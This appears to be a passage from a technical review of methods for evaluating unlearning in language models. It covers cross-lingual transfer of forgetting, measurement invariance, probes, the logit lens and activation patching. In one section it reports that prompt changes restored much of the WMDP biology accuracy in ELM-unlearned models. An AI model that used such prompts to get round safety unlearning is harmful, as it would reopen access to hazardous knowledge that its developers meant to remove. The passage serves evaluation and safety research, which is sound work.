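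The share of MMLU questions that had shifted also varied widely between languages. It was 21% to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69% in Swahili, which raised the average from 24% to 31.8%. Developers therefore have the most reason to check individual questions when they test a model in a language with little training data.

The effect of subject matter is less clear. Dhar and colleagues conclude that scientific questions are more stable because their order of difficulty agrees better between languages. But in their tests, shifted questions were most common in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (45.1%) and least common in the humanities (23.5%). The order of difficulty can stay similar while the distances between questions change, so a good correlation alone does not show that individual questions are comparable.

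In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), switching nine models between English and Chinese raised some questionnaire scores and lowered others within the same model. Subtracting a fixed amount for each language would not correct for these shifts.

### The noise floor

Translating a question also changes its wording, which can change a score even within one language. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much of the apparent effect of language could be due to rewording. He gave ten open models 362 short English test items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and calculated which continuation the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 0.5 means no preference. He then compared the effect of translating the items into seven languages with the effect of rewording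 them in English, mostly by translating them into another language and back.

Rewording moved a model's average score by about 0.008, which Kumar calls the noise floor. Translation into Spanish lowered the score by 0.007, which is within that noise floor, but translation into Hindi lowered it by 0.030, almost four times the noise floor.

Most of the noise floor comes from the limited number of items. Rewording an item changes its score by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.20. If these changes were centred on zero, their average over n items would typically differ from zero by 0.20 × √(2/(πn)), which is 0.008 for 360 items. Kumar calculates that reliably detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language.

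The averages also don't show how individual items' scores changed. Items' original scores correlated at 0.48 with their reworded scores, but at only 0.23 with their translated scores. When Kumar reworded items within Hindi or within Spanish, the correlations were above 0.8, so unreliable scores in those languages cannot explain the weak correlation with English. He concludes that a lower average does not show that a model is less biased in another language. The model may have a different pattern of preferences whose average happens to be closer to 0.5.

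Stereotyped preferences may be more sensitive to wording than factual recall is, so the 0.008 figure is not suitable for tests of unlearning. But the procedure is easy to copy. Before claiming that forgetting is weaker in French than in English, a tester can reword the English questions and see how much measured forgetting changes. If rewording alone changes it by 6 points, a 5-point gap between the languages is not evidence that language affects forgetting.

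### Does a question measure the same thing after unlearning?

Comparing a model's scores before and after unlearning also assumes invariance between the base model and the altered one. Suppose the base model scores 80% on a test with an intercept of 30 and a loading of 20, so its ability is 2.5. After unlearning, it scores 40%. If the intercept and loading are unchanged, its ability has fallen by 2, to 0.5. But if unlearning has made the model bad at choosing answer letters and lowered the intercept to 0, its ability has fallen by only 0.5, to 2.

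Psychotherapy researchers have the same difficulty with questionnaires that patients fill in before and after treatment. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* gives the example of a patient who comes to understand "often being unhappy" differently during therapy, so the score changes for reasons other than the patient's health. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* adds that this problem is especially relevant to psychological treatments because they often aim to change how patients see things. Unlearning techniques are similar, since many work by changing how a model responds to certain questions.

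Studies of patients have had mixed results. Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*, found that two symptom questionnaires worked the same way throughout treatment. They tested whether any change was small enough to ignore in 2,218 patients with anxiety and 3,922 with depression. But in *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, even the basic structure of one rating scale seemed to change in the first weeks, so configural invariance failed.

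Testing this for unlearning takes more than one base model and one unlearned model. The tester needs models with the same remaining ability, some of which reached it through unlearning and some of which never learned more in the first place. Four groups would be useful:

- models trained on different amounts of the forget material, from none to all of it;
- unlearned versions of the fully trained models, with the technique applied at several strengths;
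- fully trained models that have unlearned a different topic, to show what the technique does to test-taking when the knowledge of interest should be intact;
- never-trained models that have also been put through the technique.

The last group gives the most direct check. A model never trained on the forget material has no knowledge of it to lose, so any drop in its score must have another cause, such as disruption to how it answers questions or damage to related knowledge.

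In the first two groups, the tester can compare scores across formats as described above. If partly trained models and partly unlearned models with the same score on free-answer questions also have the same score on multiple-choice questions, the two formats are probably still comparable after unlearning. This check would not detect a general habit of refusing to answer.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gets a larger sample from a small set of models by treating each combination of a model and a test condition as a separate test-taker. Using different prompts could add more test-takers in the same way, although answers from the same model are not independent.

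Checking individual questions requires many more models than checking total scores. If the abilities are known exactly and about half the models in each group answer a question correctly, fifty models per group give a standard error of 0.4 logits for the shift in the question's difficulty. The shift must then be about 0.8 logits to be significant, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 69%. With ten models per group, it must be about 1.75 logits, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 85%. Even with about 100 models, Dhar and colleagues considered their sample too small to test individual questions for shifts in guessing.

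Fine-tuning fifty copies of a small model on invented facts is practical, but the result would apply only to that model. The floor problem also applies here, because after complete unlearning the scores vary too little to estimate how strongly they depend on ability. Invariance is therefore easiest to test on partly unlearned models, and a tester has to assume that it still holds after complete unlearning.

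### Does test theory designed for people apply to models?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that developers should not use tests made for people to measure traits in models, because a psychological test works only for the population it was calibrated on. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may produce a number but there is no pulse to measure.

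One example comes from a personality questionnaire. Among 470 people, the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%. The statement evidently does not measure the same thing in GPT-4 as in people, and it may not measure a trait in GPT-4 at all.

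This is a strong objection to saying that a model is as open-minded as the average adult. It is weaker against comparing a base model with an unlearned one, because that comparison doesn't use human scores or assume a human trait. Meredith's definition only requires that test-takers with equal ability have the same distribution of scores, and Sühr and colleagues use it to show what goes wrong with the personality questionnaire. Factual recall also has a standard outside the test, since Stephen King was born in 1947 regardless of how people or models tend to answer.

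Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training data or the order of the answer options and observe the effect directly. For example, a developer can train a small model twice, once with and once without a certain piece of knowledge, which a psychologist cannot do with a person.

Two parts of the objection still apply to unlearning. Sühr and colleagues warn that a benchmark may not be invariant even between two models if they were fine-tuned on different data, and unlearning is usually a form of fine-tuning. They also ask what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few pretrained models, so they provide far less independent evidence than 4,500 people would.

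A single score may also cover more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* found evidence of two distinct planning abilities. "Knowledge of virology" might combine recall of facts with reasoning about experiments. If a technique removed only the recall, scores would fall more in a format that relied on recall than in one that relied on reasoning, and both results would be correct.

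## Does forgetting in one language carry over to others?

Forgetting usually carries over only partly to other languages. Choi, Min and Choo (2024) concluded in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* that existing unlearning techniques did not transfer between languages at all. Later experiments found some transfer, but the amount varied widely between language pairs. Some of that variation comes from what the model could answer in each language before unlearning, or from how the tester scored its answers.

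### Unlearning in one language, testing in ten

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into nine other languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then had it unlearn two of the 200 invented authors in a single language and tested it in all ten. They repeated this for each language, using three techniques: gradient difference, gradient difference with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO.

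After gradient difference unlearning in English, the model was tested on which award the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti has won. It named the wrong award when asked in English, but still gave the correct one, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French.

The table shows results for gradient difference in five of the languages. Each figure is the probability of the correct answer after unlearning divided by its probability before.

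| Unlearned in | English | French | Korean | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

These are probabilities per token, P(a | q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. If every token of a 20-token answer kept 88% of its probability, the whole answer would keep only about 8%. The model would probably still write the same answer, because the correct token would usually remain the most likely at each step. As with ROUGE-L recall on TOFU, a model that had completely forgotten the answer would still score above zero, so 0.25 may be closer to complete forgetting than it looks.

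The amount of forgetting that carried over to other languages differed between the three techniques. Averaged over all 90 pairs of different languages, the share of probability left was 0.64 for gradient difference, 0.47 with the added penalty and 0.91 for NPO. NPO also caused less forgetting in the language it was applied to, where about 0.31 remained. Farashah and colleagues conclude that transfer hardly depends on the technique, because the patterns for the three techniques correlate at 0.77 to 0.92, but correlations don't reflect differences in the overall level.

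Forgetting carried over to other languages more for stereotypes than for facts. When Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a national stereotype, it chose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This may be because a general habit of choosing "Unknown" spreads more easily than the loss of one particular fact.

### Three confounds and their controls

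A low score in a second language may only mean that the model couldn't give the fact in that language even before unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on TOFU in one language, trained them in the same or another language to refuse questions about two of its fictional authors, and then asked about those authors in different languages. After learning the facts in English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93 out of 100 in English but only 10 in Turkish. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 4 points, to 6. Because the Turkish score was so low to begin with, neither the final score nor the small drop shows whether forgetting carried over.

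Gemma2-9B, which started at 86 in German and 47 in Russian, gives a more informative result. Unlearning in English removed 85% of both scores, although this comes from a single run. The control is to report the base model's score in every language and to compare only languages where it is well above the floor. (Comparing each language with its own earlier score also helps because translation can make questions harder or easier.)

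Even the base score can understate what a model knows. Xiang and colleagues asked questions in German to the Qwen model that had learned the facts in English. When they told it to answer in English instead of German, its score rose from 11 to about 72. The model had understood the questions and knew the facts, but could not express them in German.

The model may also be weak in the test language generally, either from the start or because unlearning damaged it. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found that Llama 2 scored 0.05 in Spanish and 0.57 in English on a broad measure of usefulness, and they based their main analysis on more multilingual models instead.

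Damage to a model's general ability in a language can be mistaken for successful unlearning. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) applied RMU to an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In German, which they left out of the unlearning data, accuracy fell from 68% to 0% on chemistry, but also from 58% to 1% on history and law, which the model was supposed to retain. Scores this far below chance on multiple-choice questions suggest that the model could no longer give a usable answer in German at all. In English, accuracy fell from 86% to 2% on chemistry but only from 84% to 63% on history and law.

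The control for this is a set of retained facts in every language. In the experiment by Farashah and colleagues, retained facts kept 90% of their probability in French and 95% in Hindi after unlearning in English with gradient difference. The forget set fell to 25% in French, so most of that loss was specific to the forgotten authors. In Hindi, the forget set fell only to 88%, and retained facts fell nearly half as much.

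A model can also give the right answer in the wrong language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then applied gradient ascent or gradient difference in English only. When they compared its answers with an answer key in the question's language, the model scored zero on the forget set in English, German, Korean and Russian, but it was answering almost every question in Chinese. They suggest that the training made the English words less likely, and the model could meet that objective by switching to Chinese words with the same meaning. Llama 3.1 similarly answered English questions in Spanish.

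They then had ChatGPT judge whether each answer had the right content, whatever its language. Qwen2 still answered 50% of the forget questions and 92% of the retained ones correctly. The 50% partly reflects guessing, since some questions had only two or three possible answers, such as a person's gender or level of education. Random guessing among the values in the dataset would get about 20% right, so 50% corresponds to knowing roughly 38% of the answers. The reported scores are also consistent with a forget set of 14 questions per language, which would give each score a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The exact amount of surviving knowledge is therefore uncertain, but the zeros were clearly wrong. Checking the retained facts would have revealed the problem here too, because the answer key gave them scores near zero in the same four languages.

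### Why does forgetting transfer only partly?

The cleanest comparison uses a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Xiang and colleagues trained on the facts in all five of their languages, so every base score was high. The table shows the change in each score, in points, averaged over five choices of authors to forget.

| Unlearned in | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
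| None (base score) | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| English | −88 | −45 | −49 | −19 | −8 |
| German | −39 | −84 | −28 | −21 | −8 |
| Turkish | −32 | −30 | −87 | −11 | −5 |
| Russian | −13 | −13 | −11 | −85 | −7 |
| Chinese | −11 | −13 | −13 | −18 | −90 |

Forgetting seems to carry over much more between languages that share a script. It carried over by 28 to 49 points between English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, but by 5 to 21 points in every pair involving Russian or Chinese. Unlearning in English affected Turkish far more than Russian, even though Russian is related to English and Turkish is not. This may be partly because an author's name usually looks the same in English and Turkish but different in Russian or Chinese. A model that has learned to refuse questions containing a certain name may not recognise that name in another script.

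Lizzo and Heck tested script more directly by writing the same Hindi questions in Devanagari and in Latin letters. They used UNLEARN, their earlier technique, which finds the directions in the weights that encode the forget set and removes them. They scored forgetting with a p-value, as in TOFU, and counted anything above 0.1 as success. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 scored 0.17 in romanised Hindi, which counts as success, and 0.04 in Devanagari, which does not. The difference between these scores is not strong evidence that script affects forgetting. The base model was also more capable in romanised Hindi (0.53 against 0.41 on the measure of usefulness), so script was not the only difference.

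In the data from Farashah and colleagues, similarity in syntax was the best linguistic predictor of transfer, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for only 12% to 16% of the variation. English and Korean are an exception to both explanations. They differ in script and are far apart in syntax, but forgetting carried over between them almost as well as between English and French.

The evidence is mixed on whether forgetting spreads better from languages with more training data. Xiang and colleagues argue that it does, and unlearning in English had the strongest effect in their table. But they also count Chinese as a language with a lot of training data, and unlearning in Chinese had about as little effect on other languages as unlearning in Russian. Farashah and colleagues put Indonesian two resource classes below English and Arabic. With gradient difference, unlearning in Indonesian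 left an average of 0.58 of the probability in other languages, close to the 0.55 for English and well below the 0.72 for Arabic. But resource classes describe how much text exists in a language, which may not match how much of it a particular model was trained on.

A third explanation is that models partly share their representation of a fact across languages. Xiang and colleagues taught a Qwen model the facts in Turkish, after which it scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, while Turkish scores on retained facts fell by 2. The English training must have affected something the model also uses to answer Turkish questions. This could be the stored fact or the model's representation of the author, which it had learned to respond to with a refusal. Transfer was also stronger between languages where the model gained more from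 answering in the language it had learned the facts in (correlation 0.50).

Lizzo and Heck edited the weights of Aya-23, another multilingual model. Removing the directions shared by all the languages they tested made the model forget the facts in every one of those languages, whereas removing the directions specific to one language affected mainly that language. This is good evidence that shared directions matter, but it does not show that forgetting would spread to a new language, because they used every tested language to find the shared directions.

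### Scoring facts across languages

All the scores so far measure each language separately, which can hide where the knowledge survives. Suppose a developer makes two models unlearn four facts and tests each model in English and German.

| Fact | Model X still answers in | Model Y still answers in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English and German | English |
| 2 | English and German | English |
| 3 | neither | German |
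| 4 | neither | German |

Models X and Y both score 50% in English and in German. But model X can no longer answer two of the four questions in either language, while a user who tries both languages can get all four facts from model Y.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose two measures that follow each fact across languages. The Knowledge Persistence Score starts from the forget-set facts that the model fails in a base language and asks how many it still gets right in another:

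persistence(l₁, l₂) = facts failed in l₁ but correct in l₂ ÷ facts failed in l₁

The final score averages this over all the comparison languages, and lower is better. With English as the base language, model X scores 0 and model Y scores 1, because Y still answers correctly in German on both facts it fails in English.

The Knowledge Separability Score compares forgotten facts with retained ones. Each fact i first gets a forgetting score:

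Sᵢ = 1 − (languages in which the model answers fact i correctly ÷ languages tested)

A second version uses the answer's average per-token probability instead of correct answers. The main form of the measure, KSS-ROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set fact has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

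KSS-ROC does not measure how much knowledge is still accessible. Suppose models X and Y both answer every retained fact in both languages. X scores 0.75 because it also answers two of its four forget-set facts in both languages. Y gets a perfect 1, although it still answers each of its four forget-set facts in one language. A tester therefore also needs the persistence score, or a count of the facts that the model answers in at least one language. Each extra language adds a chance of a lucky guess, as does each of the 15 variants of a question in SUITE.

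A variant called KSS-PR uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to damage when the forget set is small. With 38 facts to forget and 3,762 to keep, losing 5% of the retained facts would mean 188 unintended losses, about five times the number intended.

### Unlearning in several languages at once

Xiang and colleagues nearly closed the gap by unlearning in all five languages together. Scores on the forget set dropped to 0 or 1 in every language, while scores on retained facts fell by only about 1 point. Unlearning in a single language had lowered retained-fact scores in that language by 3 to 5 points, so adding languages did not increase the damage. Unlearning in several languages also carried over better to languages left out. Unlearning in English, German and Turkish together lowered the Chinese score by 58 points (give or take 20), although none of the three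 alone had lowered it by more than 8. However, these models had learned to refuse in each language, and the forget set covered only two authors.

Lizzo and Heck also found that unlearning in several languages improved forgetting in every language they held out. In the 2025 experiments by Hwang and colleagues, unlearning in all five languages also solved the problem of answers in the wrong language. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 then almost always answered in the language of the question.

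*Knowledge Beyond Language* reports less favourable results. Hwang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B 3,800 facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then made it unlearn 1%, 3% or 5% of those facts in the same languages. They also tested it in Afrikaans and Spanish, which they hadn't used for teaching or unlearning. To score the answers, they translated them into English and had another model judge the content. These are the results for NPO.

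| Share to forget | KSS-ROC, trained languages | KSS-ROC, held-out languages | Persistence, trained languages | Persistence, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Even with joint training, facts the model got wrong in one language often survived in another, especially with the larger forget sets. With the 5% forget set, NPO barely separated the facts to forget from those to keep. Persistence was lower in the held-out languages, but separation was worse, so the lower persistence doesn't show that forgetting worked better there. The model had never studied the facts in Afrikaans or Spanish, so it probably knew fewer of them in those languages to begin with. The persistence score doesn't correct for this or for lucky guesses.

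How much retained knowledge a model loses also depends on the technique. Hwang and colleagues tried pruning, which disables selected parts of the network. In the 1% forgetting setting, pruning reached a KSS-ROC of 0.90 in the trained languages, almost the same as NPO, but its KSS-PR was 0.08 compared with NPO's 0.48, because it also made the model fail on many facts it was meant to retain.

The two studies differ in model, technique, data and scorer, so it is unclear why joint unlearning worked so much better in one than in the other. In *Thesis Proposal*, Bronec and Helcl (2026) make the same complaint about cross-lingual unlearning research in general and plan a shared benchmark. The held-out languages in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Afrikaans and Spanish, both use the Latin alphabet and are closely related to, or share many words with, some of the training languages, so forgetting may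 carry over even less to a language such as Thai.

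## What do a model's internal states add to its answers?

A tester with access to a model's parameters can examine its hidden states as well as its answers. A model that gets every question about Stephen King wrong might still have hidden states from which a tester could read his birth year, 1947. If neither the answers nor the hidden states show the knowledge, that can be strong evidence of a loss, because the two measures are so different. But the result also depends on the tool used to read the hidden states, which can seem to find knowledge the model never had or miss knowledge it still has.

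### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer of weights. For four-option questions, the tester runs the model on each question, records the hidden state h at one layer, and calculates four scores, Wh + b. Training adjusts W and b until the correct letter tends to get the highest score, while the language model stays fixed. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on other questions and repeats the procedure at every layer.

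A probe's accuracy on its own training questions doesn't show that the model knows the answers. Each hidden state in Zephyr-7B contains 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit any labels for 1,000 questions, even random ones. Reporting only the best layer is also misleading. With 250 held-out questions, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the best of 32 layers could score nearly 6 points above chance by luck if the layers' errors were independent. Testers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

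The logit lens computes the probability a model would give the correct answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix U to score every possible next token, and the logit lens applies U to the earlier layer's hidden state instead. It needs no training, so it cannot learn answers from labels, but it assumes that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one.

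### Three measures of the same unlearned models

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning techniques on the WMDP biology questions. They recorded the letter each model wrote and which of the letters A to D had the highest output probability. They discuss probe results for only two techniques, RMU and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), both applied to Zephyr-7B.

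The base model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. The RMU and ELM models both scored about 30% when their most probable letter was counted as the answer. The ELM model wrote a letter for about 90% of the questions, but the RMU model wrote one for only 37%, and 39% of those letters were correct. Jang and colleagues read this as some support for the view that unlearning suppresses knowledge at the output.

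The other 63% of the questions test that view better. If the RMU model had been hiding answers by writing something other than a letter, the correct letter should still have been the most probable of the four more often than chance. It was the most probable 25% of the time, exactly the chance rate. The 39% may come from questions that RMU disrupted less, or from shortcuts such as choosing the longest option.

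Jang and colleagues also found that accuracy based on the letter the model wrote correlated closely with accuracy based on the letter it gave the highest probability. This correlation adds little, because a model that writes its most probable token gets the same score on both measures whenever that token is an answer letter.

The probes are a more independent check. They recovered no meaningful information from the RMU model, consistent with its answers. Some prompt changes restored much of the ELM models' accuracy but little of the other models'. With such a change, the probe's accuracy was also high in the ELM model that Jang and colleagues probed. The parameters had not changed, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. A hidden state contains what the model computes from a particular prompt, so a probe can miss knowledge that the prompt does not elicit.

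Four of the eight techniques also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions, so part of their effect on biology may have been general damage.

### What a probe learns from its own labels

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied image classifiers, not language models. They made networks forget whole classes of image, such as aeroplanes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer, using labelled images of every class, including the forgotten ones. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent. Every unlearned network in the table had an output accuracy below 6% on those classes.

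| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Never-trained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random-label | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |

The probe recognised 77% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images even from the hidden states of a network that had never seen that class (second row). Without this comparison, every unlearned network would seem to have kept most of what it was supposed to forget. Gao and colleagues explain that features learned from other classes transfer to new ones. The probe only had to learn from its own labels which combination of features belonged to the new class.

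On CIFAR-10, only the random-label technique left more information than the never-trained network had. On CIFAR-100, none of the three techniques did, though each class there has only 100 test images. The evidence that information survived is strongest on Tiny-ImageNet, where all three unlearned networks scored at least 24 points higher than the never-trained one.

In another experiment, which needed no probe, they applied the random-label technique to the last layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell from 94% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. The last layer scores each class by comparing the hidden state with a weight vector for that class, and the training can turn the forgotten class's vector away from the hidden states of its images. Accuracy on a class can therefore fall to zero even when the network's internal features have not changed.

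Gao and colleagues treat lower probe accuracy as better, and one of their techniques lowers it to 31% on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy is 77% for a network never trained on the class, so 31% is far too low if the aim is to match such a network.

The never-trained score also depends on how the tester sets up the network and the probe. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used the same type of network and the same CIFAR-10 images, but its probe recognised only 45.1% of the forgotten class in a never-trained network and 46.0% after SCRUB. SCRUB was within 3 points of the never-trained network in both studies, although the raw probe scores differed by almost 30 points between them.

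Yong and colleagues also report that SCRUB's hidden states still differed from those of retrained networks. On CKA, a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two retrained networks scored about 0.80 with each other on the forgotten images, while SCRUB scored 0.52 with them. Different hidden states do not necessarily mean that the knowledge survived, and CKA is poor at distinguishing language models that have the knowledge from those that lack it.

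### Controls for language models

A probe for facts should have a lower floor than a probe for aeroplanes if the tester holds out whole facts, because labels for other authors' birth years do not reveal King's. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* holds out facts by training a decoder at each layer on one part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. On TOFU, holding out whole authors would be safest, since one answer about a person can give clues to another.

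Testing a probe on held-out facts doesn't rule out every shortcut. On WMDP, a probe trained on the correct letters could learn to detect the longest option and do well on new questions too. Free-form answers can also contain the target facts when the model never learned them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found this in a considerable share of answers from a model never trained on TOFU's forget set. Running the same probe on a model never trained on the target facts measures all of these effects together.

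Random labels are a control for memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

At similar accuracy on real labels, linear probes were more selective than probes with extra layers, which could memorise more.

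This control works when the same items appear in both training and testing. If every test fact is new to the probe, a probe trained on random letters will score about 25% however much it can memorise, so the control detects little except a leak between the training and test sets. It is more useful when the test questions paraphrase the training questions. Subtracting the control score can also distort a comparison between a base model and an unlearned one, because the score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random parameters.

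### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Information can be easy to decode from a model and still not affect its answers. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose among about 50 candidate values. When it chose wrongly, a probe on the final layer identified the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

How accurately a probe reads information from a model's internal state may not show whether that state affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from certain final-layer states that no longer affected the model's prediction, but read little from middle-layer states, even though replacing those states changed the prediction. Inspecting a probe's weights does not settle which information matters either. *Decodability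 is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features closest to a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive a language model's behaviour.

The evidence required depends on the claim. If a developer promises that a person's data is gone from a model, a successful probe on held-out facts is enough to refute the promise, because anyone with the parameters could train the same probe. Showing that the model can still act on the knowledge requires an intervention on its internal states.

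One such intervention is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to score unlearned models on TOFU:

1. Run the model trained on everything and record the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Run it again, replacing its states at one layer with those of a never-trained model, and record the fall, Δ₁.
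3. Do the same with the unlearned model's states, and record the fall, Δ₂.

The ratio Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1, is the share erased at that layer. The final score is an average over layers that gives more weight to those with a large Δ₁. Because the receiving model has learned the facts, it may supply part of the answer itself. The never-trained comparison in step 2 is meant to correct for this. In a check on a model with 1 billion parameters, versions trained without 10% and 50% of the forget set scored 0.15 and 0.50, respectively.

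Lee and colleagues then tested whether different measures could distinguish 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, patching scored 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927. The best measure based on outputs alone, TOFU's ratio of wrong-answer to right-answer probabilities, scored 0.947. Measures that use internal states are therefore not always better than those that use only outputs. None of these models had gone through unlearning, so the comparison does not show how well the measures work when a technique disguises knowledge.

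### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

In one example, Lee and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. For the answer "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, while patching gave 0.21. Unlearning had apparently changed how the middle layers encoded the information, so the logit lens could no longer decode it, but the later layers of the original model still could.

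At the last layer, both measures gave the same result. The answer's tokens kept about 65% of their original probability on average, compared with 18% when the states came from the never-trained model. Cloze scoring would probably have detected this remaining knowledge without access to the middle layers.

The example casts doubt on conclusions that rest on the logit lens alone. Li and colleagues used the logit lens on their multilingual RMU models and found that recall of the forget set fell to 1.5% in English when they applied RMU at middle layers. They take this as confirmation that the knowledge is gone from the internal representations, but RMU could equally have changed how the knowledge is encoded. Their result for layer 2 is easier to interpret, because recall of retained facts in Hindi also fell, from 30% to 3.5%, which indicates general damage.

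A trained probe adapts to a new encoding, but it may miss information if it is too simple or reads the wrong layer. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) reports that unlearning reduced a linear probe's accuracy at layer 20 from 93.3% to 6.7%, about chance, but notes that the facts may persist in other layers or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Checking with a probe that has an extra layer takes little compute. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), such a probe sometimes did slightly better than a linear one on artificial tasks (85% against 80% in one case) and otherwise recovered nothing more.

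*Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that a multiple-choice probe can fail if an unlearning technique disturbs the ranking of the four answer letters, even if the hidden states still contain enough information to write out the answer. The paper's decoders generate free text instead, and they recovered forget-set information from models treated with various techniques on TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark.

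### Stable support for correct answers

Probes usually read states from one kind of prompt, but those states can change a lot when the format changes. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 16 language models that had not undergone unlearning. Its 76,766 questions covered 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, in their original wording and with changes in phrasing, format, context and language.

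For each item, the researchers averaged the late-layer hidden states within each kind of change and removed the shift that all items shared. They divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two different items of the same type to get D, and defined the item's stability as 1/(1 + D). Qwen2.5-7B's stability on factual questions averaged 0.41. This corresponds to a D of about 1.4, which means that a fact's hidden state typically moved further than the distance between two different facts.

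The shared shift was much larger, making up 93% to 96% of the squared movement. A probe trained on English multiple-choice questions could therefore fail on German ones even if the model has lost no knowledge. Testers should train a separate probe for each format, or at least correct for the shared shift.

Among items that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in the original wording, the model was correct on 83.8% of high-stability items and 66.3% of low-stability items under a kind of change that the stability measure did not include. Some of a base model's correct answers are therefore fragile before any unlearning, and their later failure in another format is poor evidence that an unlearning technique worked. The link between stability and accuracy may partly reflect how well known each fact is.

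Measures of internal stability only slightly improved predictions of which answers would fail. Output features alone scored 0.715, where 0.5 is chance, and adding the two internal measures raised the score to 0.733. Shi and colleagues also stress that a stable state may support a wrong answer, so the answers still have to be checked for correctness.

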